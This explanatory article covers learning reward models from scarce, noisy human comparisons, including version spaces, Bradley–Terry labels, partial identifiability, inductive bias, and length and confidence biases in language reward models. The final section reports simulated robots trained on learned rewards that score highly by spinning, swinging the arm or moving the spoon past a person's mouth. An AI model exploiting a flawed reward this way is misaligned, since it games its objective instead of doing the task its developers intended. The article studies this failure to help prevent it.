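# Learning reward models from few human labels: version spaces, disagreement-based queries and unreliable labellers

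## Reward models and the human judgements they learn from

A reward model is a learned function that predicts, as a number, how much people would approve of a piece of text or behaviour. Developers fit it to human judgements, usually choices between two items, and then use it to score items that nobody has judged. They use these scores in place of human approval to train chat assistants and robots, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a graceful movement. Judgements cost money, so developers collect far fewer of them than there are items to score, and a small set of judgements usually fits more than one idea of what people want.

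Suppose a company shows people pairs of answers from an assistant and asks which is better. In the first twenty comparisons, people pick the more accurate answer every time, but that answer also happens to be the longer and more confident-sounding one. A function that rewards accuracy would explain all twenty choices, and so would one that rewards length or one that rewards confidence. Now suppose the assistant gives two answers to a question about a drug dose, one short, hedged and correct, the other long, confident and wrong. The accuracy function scores the correct answer higher and the other two score the wrong one higher, but the twenty choices give no grounds for picking among the three functions.

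Real preference data show the same confounding. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed scores from 1 to 100 that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 language models in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher, the strongest association among the twelve text features they measured. People also tended to rate their chosen answer as more factual when it was longer than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues did not fact-check the answers, so the longer ones may in fact have been more factual. They also cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that readers overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

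In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and quality on lawyers' judgements. Fifty-one lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality, and the better documents tended to be longer. The researchers then rewrote the worse document in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and lawyers returned to judge the new pairs. Assuming that extra length helps the better document as much as missing length hurts it, length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better documents. The researchers decline to call this a bias, since careful legal work takes up space. The effect also varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports only a slight preference for longer answers, in data where most pairs barely differ in length.

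### From choices to scores

A reward model for an AI assistant takes a prompt and one answer as input. The model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In robot control, people compare two short clips of movement. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a network to score each moment of a clip and adds up the scores.

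One human judgement of which of two items is better is a preference label. Researchers could ask for marks out of ten instead, but people find comparisons easier and make them more reliably, according to Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. The lawyers fit that claim. When they compared two documents they picked the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, at a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. When they scored each document against a detailed list of criteria, the scores put the pair in the right order only 54.2% of the time and took 4.73 minutes per document. (Length probably helped the comparisons along.)

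A choice between two items is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, which assumes that the chance of preferring one item rises with the reward difference through a logistic curve. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two items:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, the chance of picking A is a half. If A has the higher reward, people usually pick A but sometimes pick B, and the formula gives the probability of each choice. The table lists the chance of picking B, which is the error rate, for three reward gaps, along with two quantities calculated from it.

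| Reward gap | Chance that a labeller prefers the worse item | Chance that two independent labellers agree | Information from one label, if two equally plausible reward functions disagree by this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53% | 0.04 bits |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 0.47 bits |

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the choices people made as likely as possible under this formula. It does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each choice. If people preferred A to B, the penalty is 0.13 when the network scores A two points above B, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when A is two points below B. A pair that the network gets badly wrong affects the parameters much more than one it already orders correctly by a wide margin, which has almost no effect.

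The formula contains only differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The overall scale is not fixed either. Zhou and Biyik multiply the rewards by a constant β that represents the labeller's reliability, and doubling β while halving the rewards predicts the same choices. A raw score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors are random and become rarer as the gap between rewards grows. A labeller who always rewards confidence, even when the answer is wrong, does not fit this model, and more labels from that person will not average the error away.

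Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they have an assistant write several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they change the assistant's parameters so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, give the standard objective for this training as the expected reward minus a penalty for how far the assistant's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model. (A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the labelled pairs directly.) If the reward model's training had settled on the length function in the opening case, best-of-N sampling would pick the long wrong answer about the dose, and reinforcement learning would make the assistant write more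 answers like it.

Reinforcement learning can improve or worsen a language model, depending on the reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model against several reward models and tested the results on four chat benchmarks. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers alone, the model's average score was 33.2. With reinforcement learning, it was 31.6 using an older reward model and 40.9 using one of their new ones.

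### What the labels leave open

Suppose the score in the opening case is a weighted sum of accuracy, length and confidence. Each choice of the three weights gives a candidate reward function that the learner could end up with, and the set of all candidates before any labelling is the hypothesis class. For a neural network, this class is much larger because it includes every function that some setting of the network's parameters can compute. The version space is the set of candidates that agree with all the labels collected so far. In the opening case, it still contains the accuracy, length and confidence functions after twenty labels.

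Training returns a single reward function even when several fit the labels equally well, and whatever makes it favour one of them is its inductive bias. The length of an answer is easier to compute from the text than its truth, so a network could plausibly learn to reward length even if no label favoured length over truth. Liu and colleagues saw a related tendency in early experiments that they call under-studied. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to pick up irrelevant regularities such as text format.

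The doubt about the dose question is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few labels and can be removed by collecting more. Label noise is variation or error in the labels themselves, and it remains however well the learner knows the reward. For example, people would divide evenly between two answers about the boiler that were equal in accuracy, length and confidence, even if the learner had the right reward function.

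These are easy to confuse, because both can show up as a prediction near 50%. Average the accuracy candidate and the length candidate on the dose question, and the prediction is about even, since they point in opposite directions. For the two boiler answers the prediction is also about even, since every candidate puts them level. A label on the dose question shifts the balance between the candidates. A label on the boiler answers is a coin toss. (Close pairs are another matter when the learner must get the order right on every pair, the target that Zhao and Jun set, and they argue for asking about near ties.)

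Human labels are considerably noisy in practice. Bai and colleagues (2022), who built one of the first large datasets of this kind for chat assistants, reported 63% agreement between annotators. If every pair had the same reward gap and annotators erred independently, this would imply a gap of about 1.1 and about one label in four naming the worse answer. The lawyers agreed with their colleagues' majority choice in 66.2% of cases, though they mostly saw different versions of the documents. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of annotations are ties in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison. Some datasets look much cleaner after filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted agreement statistic of 0.89 out of 1, calculated after keeping only the three annotations per sample that agreed best and dropping samples where even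 those were far apart.

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik note, so even ten perfectly reliable labels can tell apart at most 1,024 candidates. A neural network's hypothesis class has vastly more members than that. Noise reduces the information in each label further, as the last column of the table shows. When two candidates have a gap of 2 in opposite directions, one label gives less than half a bit about which is right, and with a gap of 0.5 it gives almost nothing.

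### Why labels are scarce

Human judgements take time and money to collect. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators on assistant conversations and found an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgement. Explaining their reasoning afterwards took them another four and a half to five minutes. Liu and colleagues report a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with fewer than 20 trained annotators who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that pace, they would have labelled roughly 100,000 pairs, while the project's full dataset has 40 million. Wang and colleagues needed over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for 40,476 samples, each with three to five independent judgements.

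Experts cost far more. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how the lawyers were recruited, so a comparison that took the median time was worth $4 or $32. The lawyers' work on 1,530 comparisons and a similar number of scores against criteria was valued at $48,500.

Many developers have a language model do the comparing instead of people. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 to replicate, against one or two cents for a pair that language models both write and judge. In their helpfulness tests, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget they tried up to $1,000. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three assistants they trained. That is a strong result for cheap labels, though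 another language model scored the finished assistants. The researchers checked this judge against two members of their team on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each person about as often as the two agreed with each other.

Synthetic labels do not eliminate the need for human ones. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, a common choice of labeller, tends to favour its own answers, and that nobody can mechanically verify qualities such as the pace of a story. In the pipeline of Liu and colleagues, language models did most of the labelling, but after eight rounds, reward models from the version guided by human examples averaged 83% on benchmarks, against 74 to 75% for a version without human guidance. Synthetic labels shift human effort to fewer, better-chosen examples, so the choice of examples matters more.

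The simplest method is random sampling, which draws comparisons from a pool regardless of how uncertain the model's predictions are. Any more sophisticated method has to beat this baseline. In the opening case, suppose one pair in fifty forces a choice between accuracy and length. Random sampling would need fifty labels on average to reach such a pair, and most of the other labels would confirm what all three candidates already predict.

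So the company with its twenty labels has to find out which candidate reward models remain as labels come in, which of those training produces, and which pair of answers people should judge next.

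## How each label narrows the set of candidate reward functions

The idea of keeping every rule that fits the evidence is older than reward models. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, proposed it for programs that learn general rules from labelled examples, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. He called the set of candidates that agree with every label the version space. The simplest way to find it is to list the whole hypothesis class and remove each candidate that gets an example wrong, which Mitchell calls list-then-eliminate in his lecture slides. This is impractical when the list is long.

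Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm finds the same set without listing every candidate, by storing only the set's two boundaries. The most specific boundary, S, holds the candidates that accept as few cases as the labels allow, and the most general boundary, G, holds those that accept as many as the labels allow. Every candidate between S and G also fits the labels.

### Candidate elimination on a yes/no concept

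*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a learner that predicts which news articles someone will read. Each article either has or lacks four features: crime, academic, local and music. A candidate is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "crime and not local". Since a candidate can require, forbid or ignore each feature, there are 81 such lists, plus one candidate that rejects every article.

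| Features of the article | Read? | Most specific boundary | Most general boundary | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no articles yet) | | accept nothing | accept everything | 82 |
| crime, music | yes | crime, not academic, not local, music | accept everything | 16 |
| crime | yes | crime, not academic, not local | accept everything | 8 |
| academic | no | crime, not academic, not local | "crime"; "not academic" | 6 |
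| local | no | crime, not academic, not local | "crime"; "not academic and not local" | 5 |
| crime, academic | yes | crime, not local | "crime" | 2 |

When the person reads an article, the specific boundary has to loosen until it accepts that article. The two crime articles at the top differ only in music and the person read both, so music cannot be a condition. When the person skips an article, the general boundary has to tighten. The person skipped an academic article that was not about crime, so either crime is a condition or academic articles are excluded. After labels on five of the sixteen possible articles, the remaining candidates are that the person reads all crime stories or only those that aren't local, and only a label on a local crime story can distinguish the two.

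The version space also shows which predictions the labels support and which they leave open. In Mitchell's slides, four labelled days leave six candidate rules for when somebody enjoys a sport. All six predict enjoyment on a sunny, warm day with strong wind, but only three do if the wind is light.

Five labels yield firm predictions about seven of the other eleven articles only because the candidates are restricted to lists of conditions. If any yes/no rule over the sixteen articles were a candidate, there would be 65,536 candidates, and five labels would cut that to 2,048. Exactly half of those would accept any given unlabelled article and half would reject it, so the labels would provide no information about the other articles. However, the restriction can also eliminate every candidate. If the person then reads a music article that has nothing to do with crime, no list of conditions fits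 all six labels and the version space is empty.

### Comparisons as cuts through the space of weights

A preference label narrows a class of reward functions in much the same way. Suppose the reward is linear in its features, meaning a weighted sum r(A) = w · Φ(A), where Φ(A) lists the features of item A and w lists the weights. Then

r(A) − r(B) = w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B))

If reward is a weighted sum of features and a person prefers A to B, the weights that fit are those whose dot product with A's features minus B's is positive. These weights fill the half of weight space on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) uses this fact to analyse ranked robot behaviour. Doubling every weight doesn't change any ordering, so *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi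 and Admoni, 2026) keeps only weight vectors of length one.

With two features, accuracy and length, these vectors form a circle, so a single angle t describes each candidate, with weight cos t on accuracy and sin t on length. A reward for accuracy alone is at 0 degrees, one for length alone is at 90 degrees, and one that rewards accuracy and penalises length equally is at −45 degrees. We take t = 0 as the correct candidate and assume for now that labellers make no mistakes.

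In the first comparison, the preferred item has 2 more units of accuracy and 1 more unit of length than the other. A candidate at angle t fits this label if 2 cos t + sin t > 0, which holds for every angle within 90 degrees of the direction (2, 1), at 26.6 degrees. The same calculation gives the other two cuts.

| Advantage of the preferred item (accuracy, length) | Angles that fit this label | Angles that fit all labels so far | Width of the arc |
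|---|---|---|---|
| (no labels yet) | | all | 360° |
| (2, 1) | −63.4° to 116.6° | −63.4° to 116.6° | 180° |
| (1, −2) | −153.4° to 26.6° | −63.4° to 26.6° | 90° |
| (1, 3) | −18.4° to 161.6° | −18.4° to 26.6° | 45° |

All the surviving candidates reward accuracy, and one rewards only accuracy, but they differ on length. At 26.6 degrees, a unit of length raises the reward half as much as a unit of accuracy does, and at −18.4 degrees it lowers the reward a third as much. These two end angles describe the whole version space, as Mitchell's boundaries do.

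The length-only reward fits the (2, 1) label, where the better item was also longer, but the (1, −2) label rules it out because the better item was shorter. In all twenty of the company's comparisons, the more accurate answer was longer. Every angle from 0 to 90 degrees fits a label of that kind, so any number of such labels would leave an arc at least 90 degrees wide that includes the length-only reward.

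The candidates in the remaining 45-degree arc still disagree about some pairs. Suppose a correct answer about a drug dose is one unit more accurate than a wrong answer but three units shorter. Candidates above 18.4 degrees, which span 8.1 of the 45 degrees, score the wrong answer higher. A correct label on this pair would remove only those candidates. A label on a pair where the preferred item has an advantage of (3, 1) would remove nothing, because all the remaining candidates already order that pair the same way.

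Mirenzi and Admoni measure such cuts in bits. A label that removes a share v of the remaining candidates gives −log₂(1 − v) bits, so halving the arc gives one bit and removing three quarters of it gives two. Bits add up over labels, so going from 360 to 45 degrees took three. The correct label on the dose pair would give only 0.29 bits. The opposite answer would give 2.47 bits, but it has only an 18% chance if every remaining angle is equally plausible, so the average is 0.68 bits. Mirenzi and Admoni also show that the number of bits needed to get close to the right weights grows in proportion to the number of features, so a reward with thirty features needs far more labels than one with two.

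The (2, 1), (1, −2) and (1, 3) comparisons were a lucky set, since each of them halved the arc. If the comparisons point in random directions instead, k error-free labels leave an average arc of 360/(k + 1) degrees, so reaching 45 degrees takes seven labels. The narrowing slows because fewer and fewer random comparisons cut through what remains. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* proves a faster, exponential decline in ambiguity for random constraints, but for a finite set of weight vectors. On a full circle, some wrong candidates lie arbitrarily close to the right one, and random comparisons hardly ever separate them. (Choosing comparisons that split the remaining arc evenly would avoid the slowdown.)

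*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats every setting of a neural network's parameters as a candidate reward function. Each preference label still cuts this space in two, but the cut is curved and the space may have millions of dimensions, so nobody can describe the surviving region with a pair of angles. The method instead uses a sample of candidates from that region.

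### How many random labels are enough

For a finite class, a short argument bounds the number of labels needed. The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* credit the result to Haussler (1988), and *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the proof. Call a candidate bad if it misorders more than a share ε of all comparisons. Such a candidate agrees with one randomly drawn, error-free label with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). At most |H| candidates are bad, where |H| is the size of the whole class, so the chance that any of them survives m labels is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

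m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Three weights with a hundred possible values each make a million candidates, so ln|H| is 13.8. If the error rate ε and the failure probability δ are both 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and dividing the sum of the two logarithms by ε gives about 337 labels. With that many labels, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate left in the version space misorders at most 5% of comparisons. Any remaining candidate can then be used if a 5% error rate is acceptable.

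The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A billion candidates would need 475 labels, just 138 more than a million would. Improving accuracy takes more labels. With a million candidates, bringing the error down to 1% takes 1,682. The logarithm keeps the number of labels manageable only while the class is restricted. The textbook's example has thirty yes/no features and a target of 5% error with 99% confidence. About 752 examples suffice if the candidates are lists of conditions, but the bound rises to nearly 15 billion if any rule can be a candidate.

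For neural networks, the formula requires an impractical number of labels. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has a finite number of possible settings, and putting that number into the formula gives about 1.8 trillion labels for the same 5% targets. Developers train useful reward models on a tiny fraction of that many labels, so the number of candidates can't explain their success.

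The bound also assumes that every label is correct and that the right candidate is in the class, and preference data may break both assumptions. Xie and colleagues prove that, with their cuts, the person's true reward stays in every later set if it is in the starting set and every label is correct. One wrong label can remove it permanently. If people also care about politeness and the features leave it out, there may be no angle on the circle that matches their preferences. The labels may then empty the version space, or they may narrow it around a wrong answer, which is harder to notice.

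The other assumption is that later comparisons come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose accuracy and length favour different answers in only one pair in five hundred. A reward for length alone then misorders 0.2% of pairs, well within the 5% allowance, and has about an even chance of agreeing with all 337 random labels. The bound still holds. But when a developer uses this reward to select answers or train a model, high-scoring answers are favoured, so long wrong answers will turn up much more often than in one pair in five hundred. The developer can learn little about those answers from an error rate measured on ordinary pairs.

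### Reweighting candidates when labels are noisy

People do make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model they pick the worse of two items 38% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5, and deleting a candidate over one such label would be rash. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), which teaches robots through comparisons, therefore keeps all the candidates and updates a belief over them. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for learning robot rewards from comparisons, use the standard rule for such an update, Bayes' theorem:

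new weight of a candidate ∝ old weight × probability of the observed choice under that candidate

The new weights are then rescaled to add up to one. ("Weight" here means how plausible a candidate is, and has nothing to do with the weights on accuracy and length inside it.)

Suppose we give three candidates from the circle equal weights and apply the same three labels. For the (1, −2) label, the reward gap is 1 under the accuracy-only candidate and −2 under the length-only candidate. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps into probabilities of 73% and 12% for the person's choice, so the label multiplies the ratio of the accuracy-only candidate's weight to the length-only candidate's weight by about six.

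| Candidate | Start | After (2, 1) | After (1, −2) | After (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (0°) | 33% | 35% | 63% | 57% |
| Accuracy and length equally (45°) | 33% | 36% | 29% | 33% |
| Length only (90°) | 33% | 29% | 8% | 10% |

Deletion would have left only the accuracy candidate after the (1, −2) label. Reweighting leaves the other two with a combined 43% of the weight after all three labels. The (1, 3) label slightly raises their share because the preferred item was much longer. If people answered the same three comparisons the same way again, the accuracy candidate's weight would rise to 72%. Reweighting narrows the candidates more slowly than deletion, but a candidate that loses weight through one mistaken label can regain it through later correct ones.

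Deleting candidates is the limiting case for perfectly reliable people. Multiplying every reward gap by ten makes mistakes rare, and both candidates that reward length then give the (1, −2) choice a probability below one in a thousand. The same rule works on the whole circle, or on a space with more features. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) spreads the weight over a continuous space of rewards for driving. Bıyık and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume a linear reward to keep such calculations tractable.

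### What no number of comparisons can settle

Some pairs of reward functions predict the same answer to every comparison, so no number of labels can distinguish them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions are indistinguishable under several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data. They call a reward function partially identifiable if the data narrow it down only to a group of functions. This ambiguity is harmless for uses in which every function in the group leads to the same behaviour.

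Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that it also leaves the optimal assistant unchanged when training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This is because the assistant chooses between answers to a given prompt, and the constant shifts all their rewards equally.

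The constant can cause problems if a developer compares raw scores across prompts or bases a training method on the total reward an assistant could achieve. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method of the second kind, which encourages exploration by favouring reward functions with a high achievable total. Adding a constant would raise that total without changing how well the function fits the labels. Measuring the improvement over a fixed comparison policy solves this, because the constant cancels out.

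Positive scaling is different because whether labels can detect it depends on the noise. If people never err, r and 3r always produce the same labels. If they err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their error rates depend on the size of the reward gap between the two options, so enough labels can distinguish r from 3r. Skalse and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons therefore carry more information about the reward than perfect ones.

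Labels can't determine the scale of the reward if the labeller's reliability is unknown, because higher reliability can offset smaller rewards in Zhou and Biyik's version of the formula. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes the related point that the Bradley–Terry model determines the reward up to an additive constant because it fixes the noise distribution, and that the ambiguity returns when a model must also learn how noisy each answer is.

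Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not affect best-of-N sampling, since the highest-scoring answer stays the highest. But in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the assistant moves further from that model. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the penalty.

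Error-free comparisons can hide more than the scale. Suppose a robot's task has three possible outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 10 to its owner. Rewards of 0, 9 and 10 put them in the same order, so perfect comparisons between outcomes can't separate the two versions. Now let the robot choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the robot should gamble if the middle outcome is worth 1 and play safe if it is worth 9. This is why Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as too ambiguous for finding the best behaviour in an environment with chance in it. (A linear reward with known features escapes most of this, because bending the scale would usually take it out of the class.)

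In tasks with many steps, reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on future reward. For example, if a robot fetches a mug by way of a table and future reward is not discounted, shaping might add 5 points when the robot arrives at the table and subtract 5 when it leaves. These changes cancel over the whole run, so comparisons of complete runs cannot distinguish the shaped reward from the original, provided that every run starts from a state with the same Φ and ends in a state where Φ is zero. Shaping also doesn't change which behaviour is best.

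Comparing short clips can reveal shaping, because a clip that ends at the table includes the 5 points gained but not the 5 points lost. Skalse and colleagues find that if labelling errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level, unlimited comparisons of clips determine the reward for every transition except those that can't happen. Their proof allows clips of any length, including comparisons of a single step with an empty clip, and they leave restricted lengths to future work.

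The ambiguity that matters most for behaviour is in the rewards for situations that never appear in the comparisons. Comparisons of complete runs do not constrain the reward for states that the robot cannot reach during training. This does no harm while those states stay out of reach, but if the robot moves to a building where it can reach them, its behaviour there depends on rewards that no label has constrained. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the reachable states differ greatly between training and use, there can be no guarantees, and the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

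## How training picks one reward function when many fit the labels

Training returns one of the many reward functions that fit the labels, and nothing in the output shows the developer that others exist. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes the inductive bias behind the choice to design decisions such as the optimiser, architecture, data order and regularisation.

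### Two features that rise together

Suppose the two-feature reward gives weight a to accuracy and weight b to length, and that in every labelled pair the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The reward gap is then a + b in every pair so, as before, no number of such labels can rule out a reward for length alone. The training penalty depends only on this sum, so each training step raises both weights by the same amount and a − b never changes.

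That difference is the reward gap between two answers when one is a unit more accurate but a unit shorter than the other. The model's prediction for such a pair is therefore the same after twenty thousand labels as it was before the first. If the starting weights are random, the random seed (the number that fixes them) determines which answer gets the higher reward.

Regularisation stops the learned reward function from depending on the seed, but the function can still prefer a wrong answer. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, shrinks every weight slightly at each step until the accuracy and length weights are equal. On the dose question, the correct answer is one unit more accurate but three units shorter than the wrong one, so equal weights give the wrong answer a higher reward.

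Suppose the person labels one more pair, in which one answer is one unit more accurate and the other is one unit longer, and picks the more accurate one. The length-only reward no longer fits the labels. The penalty for this pair depends only on a − b, so training increases that difference. The twenty thousand other labels have no effect on it, and neither would any number of additional labels like them.

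When the labels leave a range of weights, training's choice among them also depends on the margin, the smallest reward gap among the labelled pairs. If a linear reward fits every label, increasing its weights always reduces the penalty, so without regularisation they keep growing. Their direction slowly settles where the margin is widest for weights of a given overall size. The three comparisons in the previous section left an arc from −18.4 to 26.6 degrees, and the widest margin happens to be at 0 degrees, the right candidate. Without the (1, −2) label, the only one where people preferred the shorter item, the widest margin would be at 26.6 degrees, and the reward would favour the long wrong answer about the dose.

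A real network has to compute its own features, and some are easier to compute or more prominent than others. Suppose length varies three times as much as accuracy in the network's internal state. If both weights start at zero, training raises the weight on length three times as fast. That weight also multiplies a feature that varies three times as much, so length ends up with nine times the influence on the score.

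In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) call a similar tendency in deep networks simplicity bias. They trained classifiers to identify the vehicle in images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. In the training images, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck. On test images that mixed these pairings, classifiers trained in the ordinary way did no better than chance, as one would expect if they relied only on the digit.

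### What a reward model inherits from its base model

A language reward model starts as a pretrained language model, the base model, with a small final layer of random weights added. The base model has already learned a great deal about text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of it remains after reward training by having reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, had favoured variants of "Freedom".

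In tests of ten leading reward models on 54 prompts, Llama-based models consistently ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did when asked for something good, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any preference training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same labels and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. More labels helped, and mitigating the gap seemed to take roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In exploratory runs with a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even with that much data.

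These results show that identical labels can produce different rewards, and that tens of thousands of labels may not remove the difference. They do not show that one base model gives worse rewards, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is the correct answer. Single-word answers are also a narrow test, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

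Less is known about the effect of the random seed. UK AISI lists as an open question how much a network's behaviour in new situations depends on its random initialisation. Christian and colleagues found effects of the base model across model sizes and minor versions, and they contrast these with the idiosyncratic effects of a seed. An ensemble of reward models that differ only in seed may therefore share the base model's biases.

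### Length bias in language reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much reinforcement learning relied on length, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets. On WebGPT, which has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to questions, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% on a dataset of synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions.

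They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length and gave the highest reward to answers near a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, against 58% with the learned reward. These judges may favour length themselves, so the comparison probably makes the formula look better than it is. Still, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer. Optimising for length while staying close to the original model evidently changed more than the answers' length.

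One remedy is to balance the labelled pairs so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13 but also cut the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On the synthetic conversations, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so a reward with no correlation to length might also be wrong.

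Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, using wrong answers, correct answers of similar length and correct answers padded to more than twice that length. An older model picked the correct answer over the wrong one at about chance when their lengths were similar, and much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes preferring the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that its baseline reward models gave longer mathematical answers markedly lower scores.

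The same five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This bias could lower the score of the short, hedged and correct answer about the drug dose.

Correcting one feature can also shift the reward onto another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty for each token. Answers became shorter but also more confident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while staying the same on multiple-choice ones. Without the length penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The opening case with three candidates has the same structure.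 If accuracy, length and confidence rise together in the labels, confidence still fits them just as well after length is ruled out.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction of a bias from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overshot, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The difference shows up in the answers the assistant produces after optimisation. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported the evidence needed to rule out the substitution of one bias for another.

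### Accurate reward models that fail in use

In robotics, researchers can write down the true reward and check whether a learned one leads to the right behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this for three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means that a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what matters. The researchers generated robot movements of varying quality, used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of them, and trained a small neural network on the labelled pairs. They trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

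| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Folding the arm and spinning fast |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Moving the spoon past the mouth, behind the head |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Swinging the end of the arm in a circle |

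In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the spinning robot a score of 45.0 and the successful robot 3.4. The spinning robot had optimised this reward very well, so the robots' learning algorithm was not at fault.

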